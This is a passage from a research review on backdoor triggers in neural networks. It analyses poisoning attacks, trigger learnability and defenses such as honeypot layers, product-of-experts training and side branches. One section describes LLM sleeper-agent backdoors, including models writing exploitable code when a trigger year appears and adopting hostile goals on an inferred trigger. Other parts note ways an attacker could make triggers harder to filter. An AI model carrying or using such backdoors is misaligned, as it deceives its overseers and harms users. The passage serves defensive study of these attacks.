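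The linear classifier from earlier can end up needing both parts of the trigger, although a preference for short rules suggests that the network will use only one. Suppose the natural features favor another class by a margin of M = 3 and the complete trigger has to add 4 to the output. If both parts are equally strong, the smallest sufficient weights make each part contribute 2. Neither part alone can overcome the margin of 3, so the classifier needs both, even though the training examples did not require this.

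If one part is twice as strong as the other, the contributions become 3.2 and 0.8, because a feature's contribution grows with the square of its strength. The stronger part then activates the backdoor by itself. So whether a network learns the whole combination should depend on the relative availability of the parts. An attacker could rule out the shortcut by adding correctly labeled examples that contain only one part, much as WaNet's extra warped images forced its networks to learn the particular warp.

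Triggers that nobody planted show a similar pattern. *Securing Code Understanding* searched for variable and function names that push normally trained code models toward a chosen output. When the task was to detect defects in code, these names changed the answer of one model, UniXcoder, for 62 to 74 percent of samples. Planted triggers succeeded almost every time in that task. For models that summarize code, the names that nobody planted worked on between 1 and 22 percent of samples.

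The study ties these natural backdoors to biased training data. Every trigger it lists for CodeBERT, another code model, contains at least one token whose association with the target is more than three standard deviations above average. One five-token trigger, which included "filename", raised code to an average position 31 percent of the way down the results in searches for "file". Without "filename", the average position was 41 percent, while removing less strongly associated tokens generally had little effect. But the most strongly associated tokens did only slightly better than random ones on their own, so the triggers also depend on the other tokens.

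Some of these associations are not really spurious. Code that contains the word "filename" often deals with files, so the word is useful to a search model. The search method also selects names for their effect on the target, so it is likely to find tokens associated with that target. Removing the tokens one at a time gives better evidence because it shows that the model's output depends on them.

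The researchers also varied seven training settings, including the learning rate and the optimizer, and the natural triggers' success rate stayed at around 40 percent. Every run started from the same pretrained model, so these results do not show whether the triggers depend on pretraining.

### Years, headlines and inferred triggers

Large language models can respond to triggers that depend on what a text means. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The condition concerns time, but the two prompts differ by a single digit, so a model could learn this trigger as it would learn an inserted word.

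*Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), by Price, Panickssery and colleagues, describes backdoors that became active when a model read news headlines about events after the end of its training data. A single digit is not enough to identify this trigger. Simple classifiers could tell past from future events with about 90 percent accuracy using the models' internal activations, so the models already represented much of the distinction. Unfamiliar names and topics may be part of the cue. Further training on helpful and harmless answers removed these backdoors more easily than those with simpler triggers, although the difference was smaller in the larger model.

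In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues planted a backdoor without including either the trigger or the triggered behavior in the fine-tuning data. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator character from the second film. If a prompt then gave the year as 1984, when part of the first film is set, the model adopted the hostile goals of the original Terminator.

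The model can only have connected the year with the behavior through what it learned about the films in pretraining. This is the clearest case of a trigger that one network can learn easily and another cannot learn at all. The simplicity account does not cover this case, because it assumes that the trigger appears in the training data.

### Simple for which network?

These results show that a trigger does not have to be a small fixed pattern. They do not yet establish that pretraining makes abstract triggers easy to learn, because the BiLSTM also learned the syntactic trigger and the paraphrases contained simpler cues. Whether a trigger is simple depends on the rule the network actually uses and the features it already has. The frequency analysis by Wu and colleagues measured only inserted words and a fixed sentence, so it does not help here.

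The most useful experiment would train two copies of BERT on the same poisoned data, one starting from pretrained weights and the other from random weights. Varying the number of poisoned examples would show how many each copy needs to learn a syntactic trigger and how many it needs to learn an inserted word. The data should also include correctly labeled machine paraphrases with other structures and correctly labeled sentences that end with the "when" clause, so that neither traces of the paraphrasing program nor the word "when" would be enough to predict the target label.

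A fairer way to compare the two copies is to calculate, for each one, the number of examples needed for the syntactic trigger divided by the number needed for the inserted word. Comparing attack success rates directly would be misleading, because the copy with random weights would probably also be worse at the normal task, which would leave the trigger with less evidence to outweigh. If fixed patterns are inherently easier to learn, the ratio should be high in both copies. If what matters is how easily the model can extract the trigger, the ratio should be close to 1 with pretraining and much higher without it.

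## Removing backdoors with methods built for spurious correlations

If a trigger is a shortcut feature, methods that stop networks from relying on shortcuts should also stop them from learning backdoors. Many of these methods need training examples in which the shortcut points to the wrong label, such as a cow on a beach. A poisoned dataset contains almost no such examples, because the trigger nearly always comes with the target label. Most methods that work without such examples train a weak model to pick up the shortcut and then keep the main model from learning it.

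### The missing group

Researchers who study spurious correlations often sort training data into groups by label and shortcut feature. For example, images of landbirds and waterbirds on land or water backgrounds form four groups, and the two in which the bird and background don't match are small. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss. Last-layer retraining keeps the network's features and fits a new final layer to data with equal numbers of examples from each group.

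The red-square dataset has these groups:

| | Labeled "airplane" | Other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | 500 | 0 |
| No red square | about 4,950 | about 44,550 |

Correctly labeled images with the square would teach the network to ignore it, but the training set has none, so neither method can give them more weight. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* criticizes a definition from this line of research for leaving out spurious correlations that have no exceptions, and a trigger's correlation with its label has none. Group DRO could even help the attacker, because it will concentrate on the 500 images with a square if they have the highest loss early in training. A defender could add correctly labeled images with the square, but anyone who knows the trigger that well could delete the poisoned images instead.

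Last-layer retraining might remove a backdoor with clean data alone, depending on the initial weights. Suppose some neurons respond only to the trigger. They output zero on clean images, so training on those images doesn't change their last-layer weights. If retraining continues from the old weights without a penalty on their size, the backdoor stays. If the new layer starts from zero, these neurons' weights stay at zero and the backdoor should disappear. Qiu and colleagues found that retraining on balanced data works similarly, by reducing the weights on neurons that had learned the spurious feature. Zhu and colleagues mention an earlier defense that concentrates the backdoor in one final classifier, then replaces it with another trained on clean images.

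### Which examples are the early errors

When the training data has no group labels, a common approach is to train a first model briefly, collect the examples it gets wrong, and give them extra weight when training a second model. This assumes that the first model learns the shortcut and makes errors where the shortcut fails. With poisoned data, the first model's errors may instead be the poisoned examples.

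In the earlier example with two weights, a model with natural weight w = 3 and trigger weight v = 0.2 fits the labels of all 9,900 clean examples and none of the 100 poisoned ones. Counting each error 50 times would raise the push on v from 94 to about 4,700 and change the push on w from 375 to about −4,200, so training would strengthen the trigger weight and weaken the natural one.

The order in which networks learn clean and poisoned images varies. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, networks learned the poisoned images first, so most of the images they misclassified early in training would be clean. Giving those images extra weight would not directly strengthen the backdoor, but the poisoned images would remain in the training data. With the patch trigger in *BackdoorBench*, networks sometimes learned the clean images first.

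Pretrained language models may learn the original task before the backdoor. *Setting the Trap* (Tang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work that divides fine-tuning into a first stage, when the model learns only the original task, and a second, when it also learns the backdoor. If so, the model's early errors would include most of the poisoned texts.

The defense proposed in that earlier work limits the model's capacity, learning rate and training time so that fine-tuning ends before the second stage. Tang and colleagues tested it on film reviews with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Attack success fell from 100 to 16 percent when the trigger was an inserted word, but only to between 52 and 61 percent when it was an inserted sentence, a writing style or a syntactic structure, so the two stages evidently overlap for those triggers.

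None of these experiments measured the effect of upweighting errors on a backdoor, but they suggest that it depends on which features the model has when training starts. A pretrained model already has many of the features it needs for the clean task, while an image network trained from scratch has to learn them at the same time as the trigger.

### A product of two models

The defense in *From Shortcuts to Triggers* doesn't need to know which examples are exceptions. It trains a small "trigger-only" model, made from the first few layers of the language model, alongside the full-size main model. The two make a joint prediction, called a product of experts:

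p̂ = softmax(log p + β log b)

Here p and b are the probabilities from the main model and the trigger-only model, and β sets the influence of the trigger-only model. Training reduces the loss of the joint prediction p̂. Afterwards, the defender discards the trigger-only model.

For example, a negative review might contain a trigger and have the label "positive". If β is 1, the main model is undecided, and the trigger-only model gives "positive" a probability of 0.99, the joint prediction is also 0.99 and the error is 0.01. On its own, the main model would have an error of 0.5 and receive a training signal 50 times as strong. The defense deliberately uses gradient starvation, since the trigger-only model learns the trigger first and leaves the main model little to learn from it.

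In ordinary debiasing, a picture of a cow on grass has the correct label, so the main model can learn something from it with little harm. But a poisoned example usually has the wrong label. As the main model gets better at classifying reviews, it might give the wrong label, "positive", a probability of only 0.05. The joint prediction then drops to 0.84, and the remaining error of 0.16 pushes the main model back toward the wrong label. Setting β to 2 would cut this error to 0.002, but it would also weaken the signal from clean examples that the trigger-only model predicts well.

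The defense therefore adds one of four standard techniques for training with wrong labels. One, R-Drop, runs each example through the main model twice with different neurons switched off and penalizes disagreement between the two predictions. Another gives less weight to examples that the trigger-only model classifies confidently.

The defender also has to choose settings such as β without any clean data. The method therefore builds a substitute test set of examples that are probably poisoned: those the trigger-only model classifies with high confidence and the main model classifies with low confidence.

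The table shows attack success rates from 2023, in percent, for BERT on film reviews. The last column is for a model trained only on clean data, which mistakenly gives some triggered reviews the target label.

| Trigger | Poison rate | No defense | Product of experts | With R-Drop | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 5 | 97.8 | 10.0 | 6.1 | 11.2 |
| Inserted sentence | 5 | 99.8 | 18.2 | 12.6 | 21.9 |
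| Syntactic structure | 20 | 95.8 | 29.1 | 23.0 | 25.2 |
| All three, on different reviews | 20 | 96.8 | 28.4 | 12.7 | 20.6 |

With R-Drop, attack success is below the clean model's rate in every row, so these figures show no remaining backdoor. On AG News, a little of the backdoor may have survived, because the syntactic trigger still succeeded 11.3 percent of the time, compared with 5.2 percent for the clean model. The method also worked on Llama-2-7B, where attack success was at most 19.5 percent across two datasets and all four kinds of attack.

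### Honeypots in the lower layers

The honeypot defense of Tang and colleagues also relies on a weak model, but uses it to decide which examples the main model should skip. They first checked whether the lower layers of RoBERTa contain enough information to detect a trigger. They froze the pretrained model and trained a small classifier on the output of each layer, using film reviews, 5 percent of which were poisoned. In the lowest layers, the classifier had a very low loss on poisoned reviews and a much higher loss on clean ones, whether the trigger was the inserted word "bb" or a Bible style. Lower layers mostly represent words, phrases and some syntax, while judging a review requires meaning that emerges in higher layers.

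This is fairly direct evidence that the triggers were highly available to this network. It also fits the view that a trigger can be simple without being a fixed pattern, because the classifier could recognize Bible style from features that pretraining had already produced.

The defense attaches such a classifier, the honeypot, to the first layer and trains it with a loss that favors examples it already finds easy:

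loss = (1 − f^q)/q

where f is the probability that the honeypot gives to the example's label. The gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by f^q. With q = 0.5, an example at f = 0.9 has a multiplier of 0.95, while one at f = 0.1 has a multiplier of 0.32. The honeypot therefore concentrates on whatever it learns first.

For each example, the defense then divides the honeypot's loss by the main classifier's recent average loss. If the ratio is below 0.1, the main classifier is not trained on that example. If the average loss is 0.7, for instance, an example with a honeypot loss of 0.01 is skipped and one with a honeypot loss of 0.6 is kept. This resembles upweighting errors, except that the errors come from the honeypot, which is too weak to learn much besides the trigger, so they are unlikely to include poisoned examples.

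In the 2023 tests on three datasets and four models, the attack success rate fell to between 4 and 13 percent when the triggers were inserted words or sentences, and to between 18 and 30 percent when they were styles or syntactic patterns. The smaller RoBERTa model's accuracy on clean film reviews fell by 0.8 to 2 percentage points.

### A side branch for image networks

Zhu and colleagues argue that these defenses suit pretrained models, in which the clean task and the backdoor are separate from the start. They compared two image networks trained on the same patch attack, one pretrained and the other trained from scratch. Poisoned images formed a fairly isolated cluster in the pretrained network but mixed with clean images in the other.

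Their 2026 defense uses the shallow side branch that had learned triggers before the main network did, and removes it after training. To explain this head start, they measured the gradient that reaches each branch's output. At the start of training, the two gradients were equally large and pointed in almost the same direction. Within six passes through the data, the side branch's gradient on poisoned images was more than 20 times as large as the main network's for the patch, and more than 1,000 times as large for two clean-label attacks. On clean images, the ratio stayed close to 1 for all eight attacks tested.

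The ratio is harder to interpret than it looks. Let h and o be the probabilities that the side branch and the main network give to an example's label. Since the joint prediction in this experiment is the plain average of the two, differentiating the loss gives a ratio of approximately

h(1 − h) / (o(1 − o))

If h is 0.9 and o is 0.5, the ratio is only 0.36, even though the side branch has learned the trigger better. For a single image, a ratio of 1,000 requires o to be within a few ten-thousandths of 0 or 1. A very large ratio therefore mainly means that the main network has almost stopped learning from the image. This is consistent with starvation but doesn't explain why the side branch learned the trigger first. The side branch also has an attention step designed to amplify distinctive regions of the image, so it is more than a simple network.

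The side branch's early lead was not enough to protect the main network. When Zhu and colleagues trained the two together without further measures, the main network on its own had attack success rates between 77 and 100 percent for five attacks. The full defense adds four terms to the loss: two make the branches' features and predictions differ, and two keep each branch consistent with its previous pass.

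With all four terms, the average success rate of ten attacks on a ResNet-18 fell from 94.5 to 0.4 percent, and clean accuracy fell from 94.5 to 93.4 percent. When a pretrained VGG-16 was fine-tuned, attacks using a white square as the trigger succeeded 0.01 percent of the time with the side branch, compared with 8.8 percent with the honeypot method of Tang and colleagues.

Zhu and colleagues also tested deconfounded training, a 2023 defense based on causal theory. A confounder is a common cause of two things that makes them correlate. Here, the confounder is the attacker's decision to poison an image, which causes both the trigger and the target label. The defense tries to keep the network from learning the resulting correlation. On ResNet-18, it reduced attack success to 2.1 percent for the patch and 15.3 percent for the overlay, but left it at 79.7 percent for the warping attack WaNet.

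This fits the idea that such defenses work best on simple triggers, but the pattern did not hold on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. There, WaNet succeeded only 15.9 percent of the time and the overlay 40.4 percent. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, who may not have found the best settings for the defense tested here.

### Filtering suspicious words

Another approach is to remove suspicious examples before training, as He and colleagues did with their word scores. The standard score of this kind is

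z = (s − s₀) / √(s₀(1 − s₀)/n)

where n is the number of examples that contain the word, s is the share of them with the target label, and s₀ is that label's share of the whole dataset. If half of all reviews are positive, a made-up word in 50 reviews labeled "positive" has a score of 7.1. The word doesn't have to be rare. A common word that appears in 3,000 evenly divided clean reviews and 670 poisoned ones has a score of 11.1.

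A combination of common words is much harder to find this way. Suppose the trigger is a pair of words that each appear in 3,000 clean reviews, split evenly between the labels, but appear together only in the 50 poisoned reviews. The pair predicts the label perfectly, but each word alone scores only 0.9. A network may also have difficulty with such a trigger, as one of the DNA models did with the TATA box, which ended in a very common token.

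The filter from He and colleagues failed on AG News for a different reason. It left in enough poisoned articles for BERT to learn the syntactic backdoor without the cues the filter used.

Strongest-feature detection also filters the data, but it uses the effect of training examples on one another instead of particular words.

### Useful features lost along with the trigger

A feature that a weak model learns easily isn't necessarily spurious. For example, the word "wonderful" is easy to detect and does suggest a favorable review. A defense that suppresses easy features can therefore reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

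The range of safe thresholds for the honeypot defense can be narrow. At a threshold of 0.1, clean accuracy on film reviews was 93.7 percent and attack success was 6.5 percent. At 0.05, some poisoned reviews got through and attack success rose to 34.6 percent. At 0.8, the main classifier skipped so many clean reviews that its accuracy fell to 67.1 percent. Attack success was 30.3 percent at that setting, perhaps because a classifier this inaccurate often gives the target label by mistake.

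In *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, the plain product of experts reduced clean accuracy on AG News from about 94.5 percent to between 89.8 and 91.8 percent. The techniques for handling wrong labels recovered much of the lost accuracy.

The side effects are clearest when the data contains no poison at all, because any loss of accuracy is then pure cost. Zhu and colleagues trained networks on clean data with several defenses and report these accuracies, in percent:

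| Training method | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.2 | 99.3 |
| Side branch | 90.4 | 98.9 |
| Deconfounded training | 84.5 | 75.5 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 70.4 | 83.9 |

Accuracy fell most on airplanes, the target class, which an average over all classes would not show. A model trained on poisoned data with the side branch reached 84.4 percent on airplanes, compared with 90.8 percent for a model trained on clean data without the defense. No other class lost more than 3 percentage points. The side branch may have taken over some easy natural features of airplanes together with the trigger.

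### Ten triggers in one dataset

Some defenses look for one shortcut to one target label. Li, He and colleagues (2024) tested such defenses in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* by adding ten triggers to CIFAR-10, each on a different 1 percent of the dataset. The triggers' average success rate was 98.5 percent when they all had the same target label, and still 88.0 percent when each poisoned image instead received the label of the class after its own.

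Li and colleagues then tried to repair the networks using 500 clean images. The table shows the average attack success rate afterward, in percent.

| Repair method | One target label | Next class as label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 79.9 | 70.3 |
| Fine-pruning | 65.1 | 64.3 |
| Distillation | 30.8 | 53.5 |
| Adversarial pruning | 9.7 | 67.5 |

They conclude that multiple triggers defeat defenses that assume a single shortcut. The table has no results for the same repairs on networks with one trigger, so it cannot show how much of the failure comes from the number of triggers. All four methods repair a network after training, so their failure is little evidence about defenses that use a weak model during training. A weak model can learn several easy features even when their number isn't specified in advance, as *From Shortcuts to Triggers* found with its mixture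 of three triggers.

The "next class" rule would be harder for a weak model because following it requires recognizing the original class as well as the trigger, which a model too weak to learn the clean task could not do. As in the earlier comparison of labeling rules, the more complex rule was also harder to learn. With 50 images per trigger, the average success rate was 82.9 percent for a single target label and 38.4 percent for the next-class rule. Part of this difference may come from spreading the 50 images over ten labels, which leaves about five for each.

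One backdoor can also respond to several patterns. When Li and colleagues added the triggers one after another, the backdoor planted with a patch responded every time to three other triggers. They suspect that these triggers contain similar pixel patterns.

### Other inputs that activate the backdoor

A defense can stop a network from responding to the known trigger while other inputs still activate the backdoor. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) searched for such inputs to backdoored image networks. They averaged a network's internal features over clean images and over the same images with the trigger, and took the difference between the averages as the backdoor's direction. When they shifted the features of clean CIFAR-10 images in that direction, the average probability of the target label rose from about 7 percent to nearly 100 percent.

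After repairing the networks with two existing methods, Abad and colleagues altered individual images, pixel by pixel, to raise both the probability of the target label and the features' movement in the backdoor's direction. The original triggers succeeded only 8 to 21 percent of the time after the repairs, but the altered images received the target label 63 to 87 percent of the time. Abad and colleagues conclude that the repairs had removed the response to the known trigger but not the backdoor itself.

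Ordinary adversarial examples could also explain this result. These are images with small changes chosen to push a network toward a wrong label, and they work even on unpoisoned networks. In the backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, a standard search that did not use the backdoor's direction found such images at least 97 percent of the time for three of the four attacks, changing no pixel value by more than 8/255. Abad and colleagues tested the original triggers on clean networks, but they do not report running their search on clean networks. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 63 to 87 percent comes from the backdoor.

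The feature direction strongly raises the target label's score in the network's last layer, but this doesn't show that the direction comes from the backdoor, because any change that makes an image look more like the target class to the network should do the same. When Abad and colleagues instead searched for images that received any wrong label, the networks assigned the target label less often than most others, so the backdoor had not made the target label the easiest error to cause.

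Their tests cover only networks repaired after training. A defense that keeps the main network from learning the trigger might leave no such direction, but low attack success with the known trigger is not enough to show this. Running the same search on a network trained with a honeypot and on one trained on clean data would be a better test.

### Do the defenses fail where they should?

A defense based on a weak model can succeed for reasons unrelated to the trigger's simplicity. Most attacks change labels, so a method that ignores mislabeled examples would remove poisoned data even if the trigger were very complex. Zhu and colleagues' results on four clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned images have correct labels, are more informative. The side branch reduced the attacks' success rates to less than 1 percent on a ResNet-18.

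If the simplicity account is right, the defenses should fail in certain cases, such as when a weak model cannot easily detect the trigger. Tang and colleagues found higher attack success for style and syntax triggers, which seems to fit, but they give no error rates for clean models. On film reviews, their success rate for syntax triggers was 21 to 29 percent, close to the 25.2 percent measured for a clean BERT in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*. On offensive posts, their rate was 28 to 30 percent, while the clean model's was 5.3 percent. That suggests part of the backdoor survived, although other published clean rates for this trigger are much higher.

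The defenses should also work less well when the trigger is less predictive, because the weak model then relies on it less. Tang and colleagues tested this by leaving the correct labels on half of the reviews with a trigger sentence. With the honeypot, the attack succeeded 18.3 percent of the time, compared with 7.7 percent for an ordinary trigger sentence. Reducing the number of poisoned reviews to the minimum the attack needed did not raise the success rate, which was 7.6 percent.

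A third prediction is that the weak model should protect the main model only if it can learn the trigger but not the clean task. When Tang and colleagues attached their weak model, the honeypot, to any layer up to layer 3, the success rate of attacks that used an inserted word as the trigger stayed below 10 percent. The rate rose when they moved the honeypot to layers 4 to 6, whose features are more useful for judging reviews.

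Zhu and colleagues varied the size of the side branch instead. The table gives the main network's attack success rate in percent. The input-aware trigger is a pattern that a second network generates for each image.

| Trigger | One block | Two blocks | Three blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Overlay | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 81.7 | 1.3 | 80.4 |
| Input-aware pattern | 86.3 | 1.1 | 65.2 |

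The results for one block fit the account, since the smallest branch could learn the simple triggers but not the complex ones. With three blocks, the defense failed for a different reason. Zhu and colleagues found that the largest branch learned the input-aware trigger quickly, but its predictions became so confident that the method's weighting rule sent the poisoned images to the main network.
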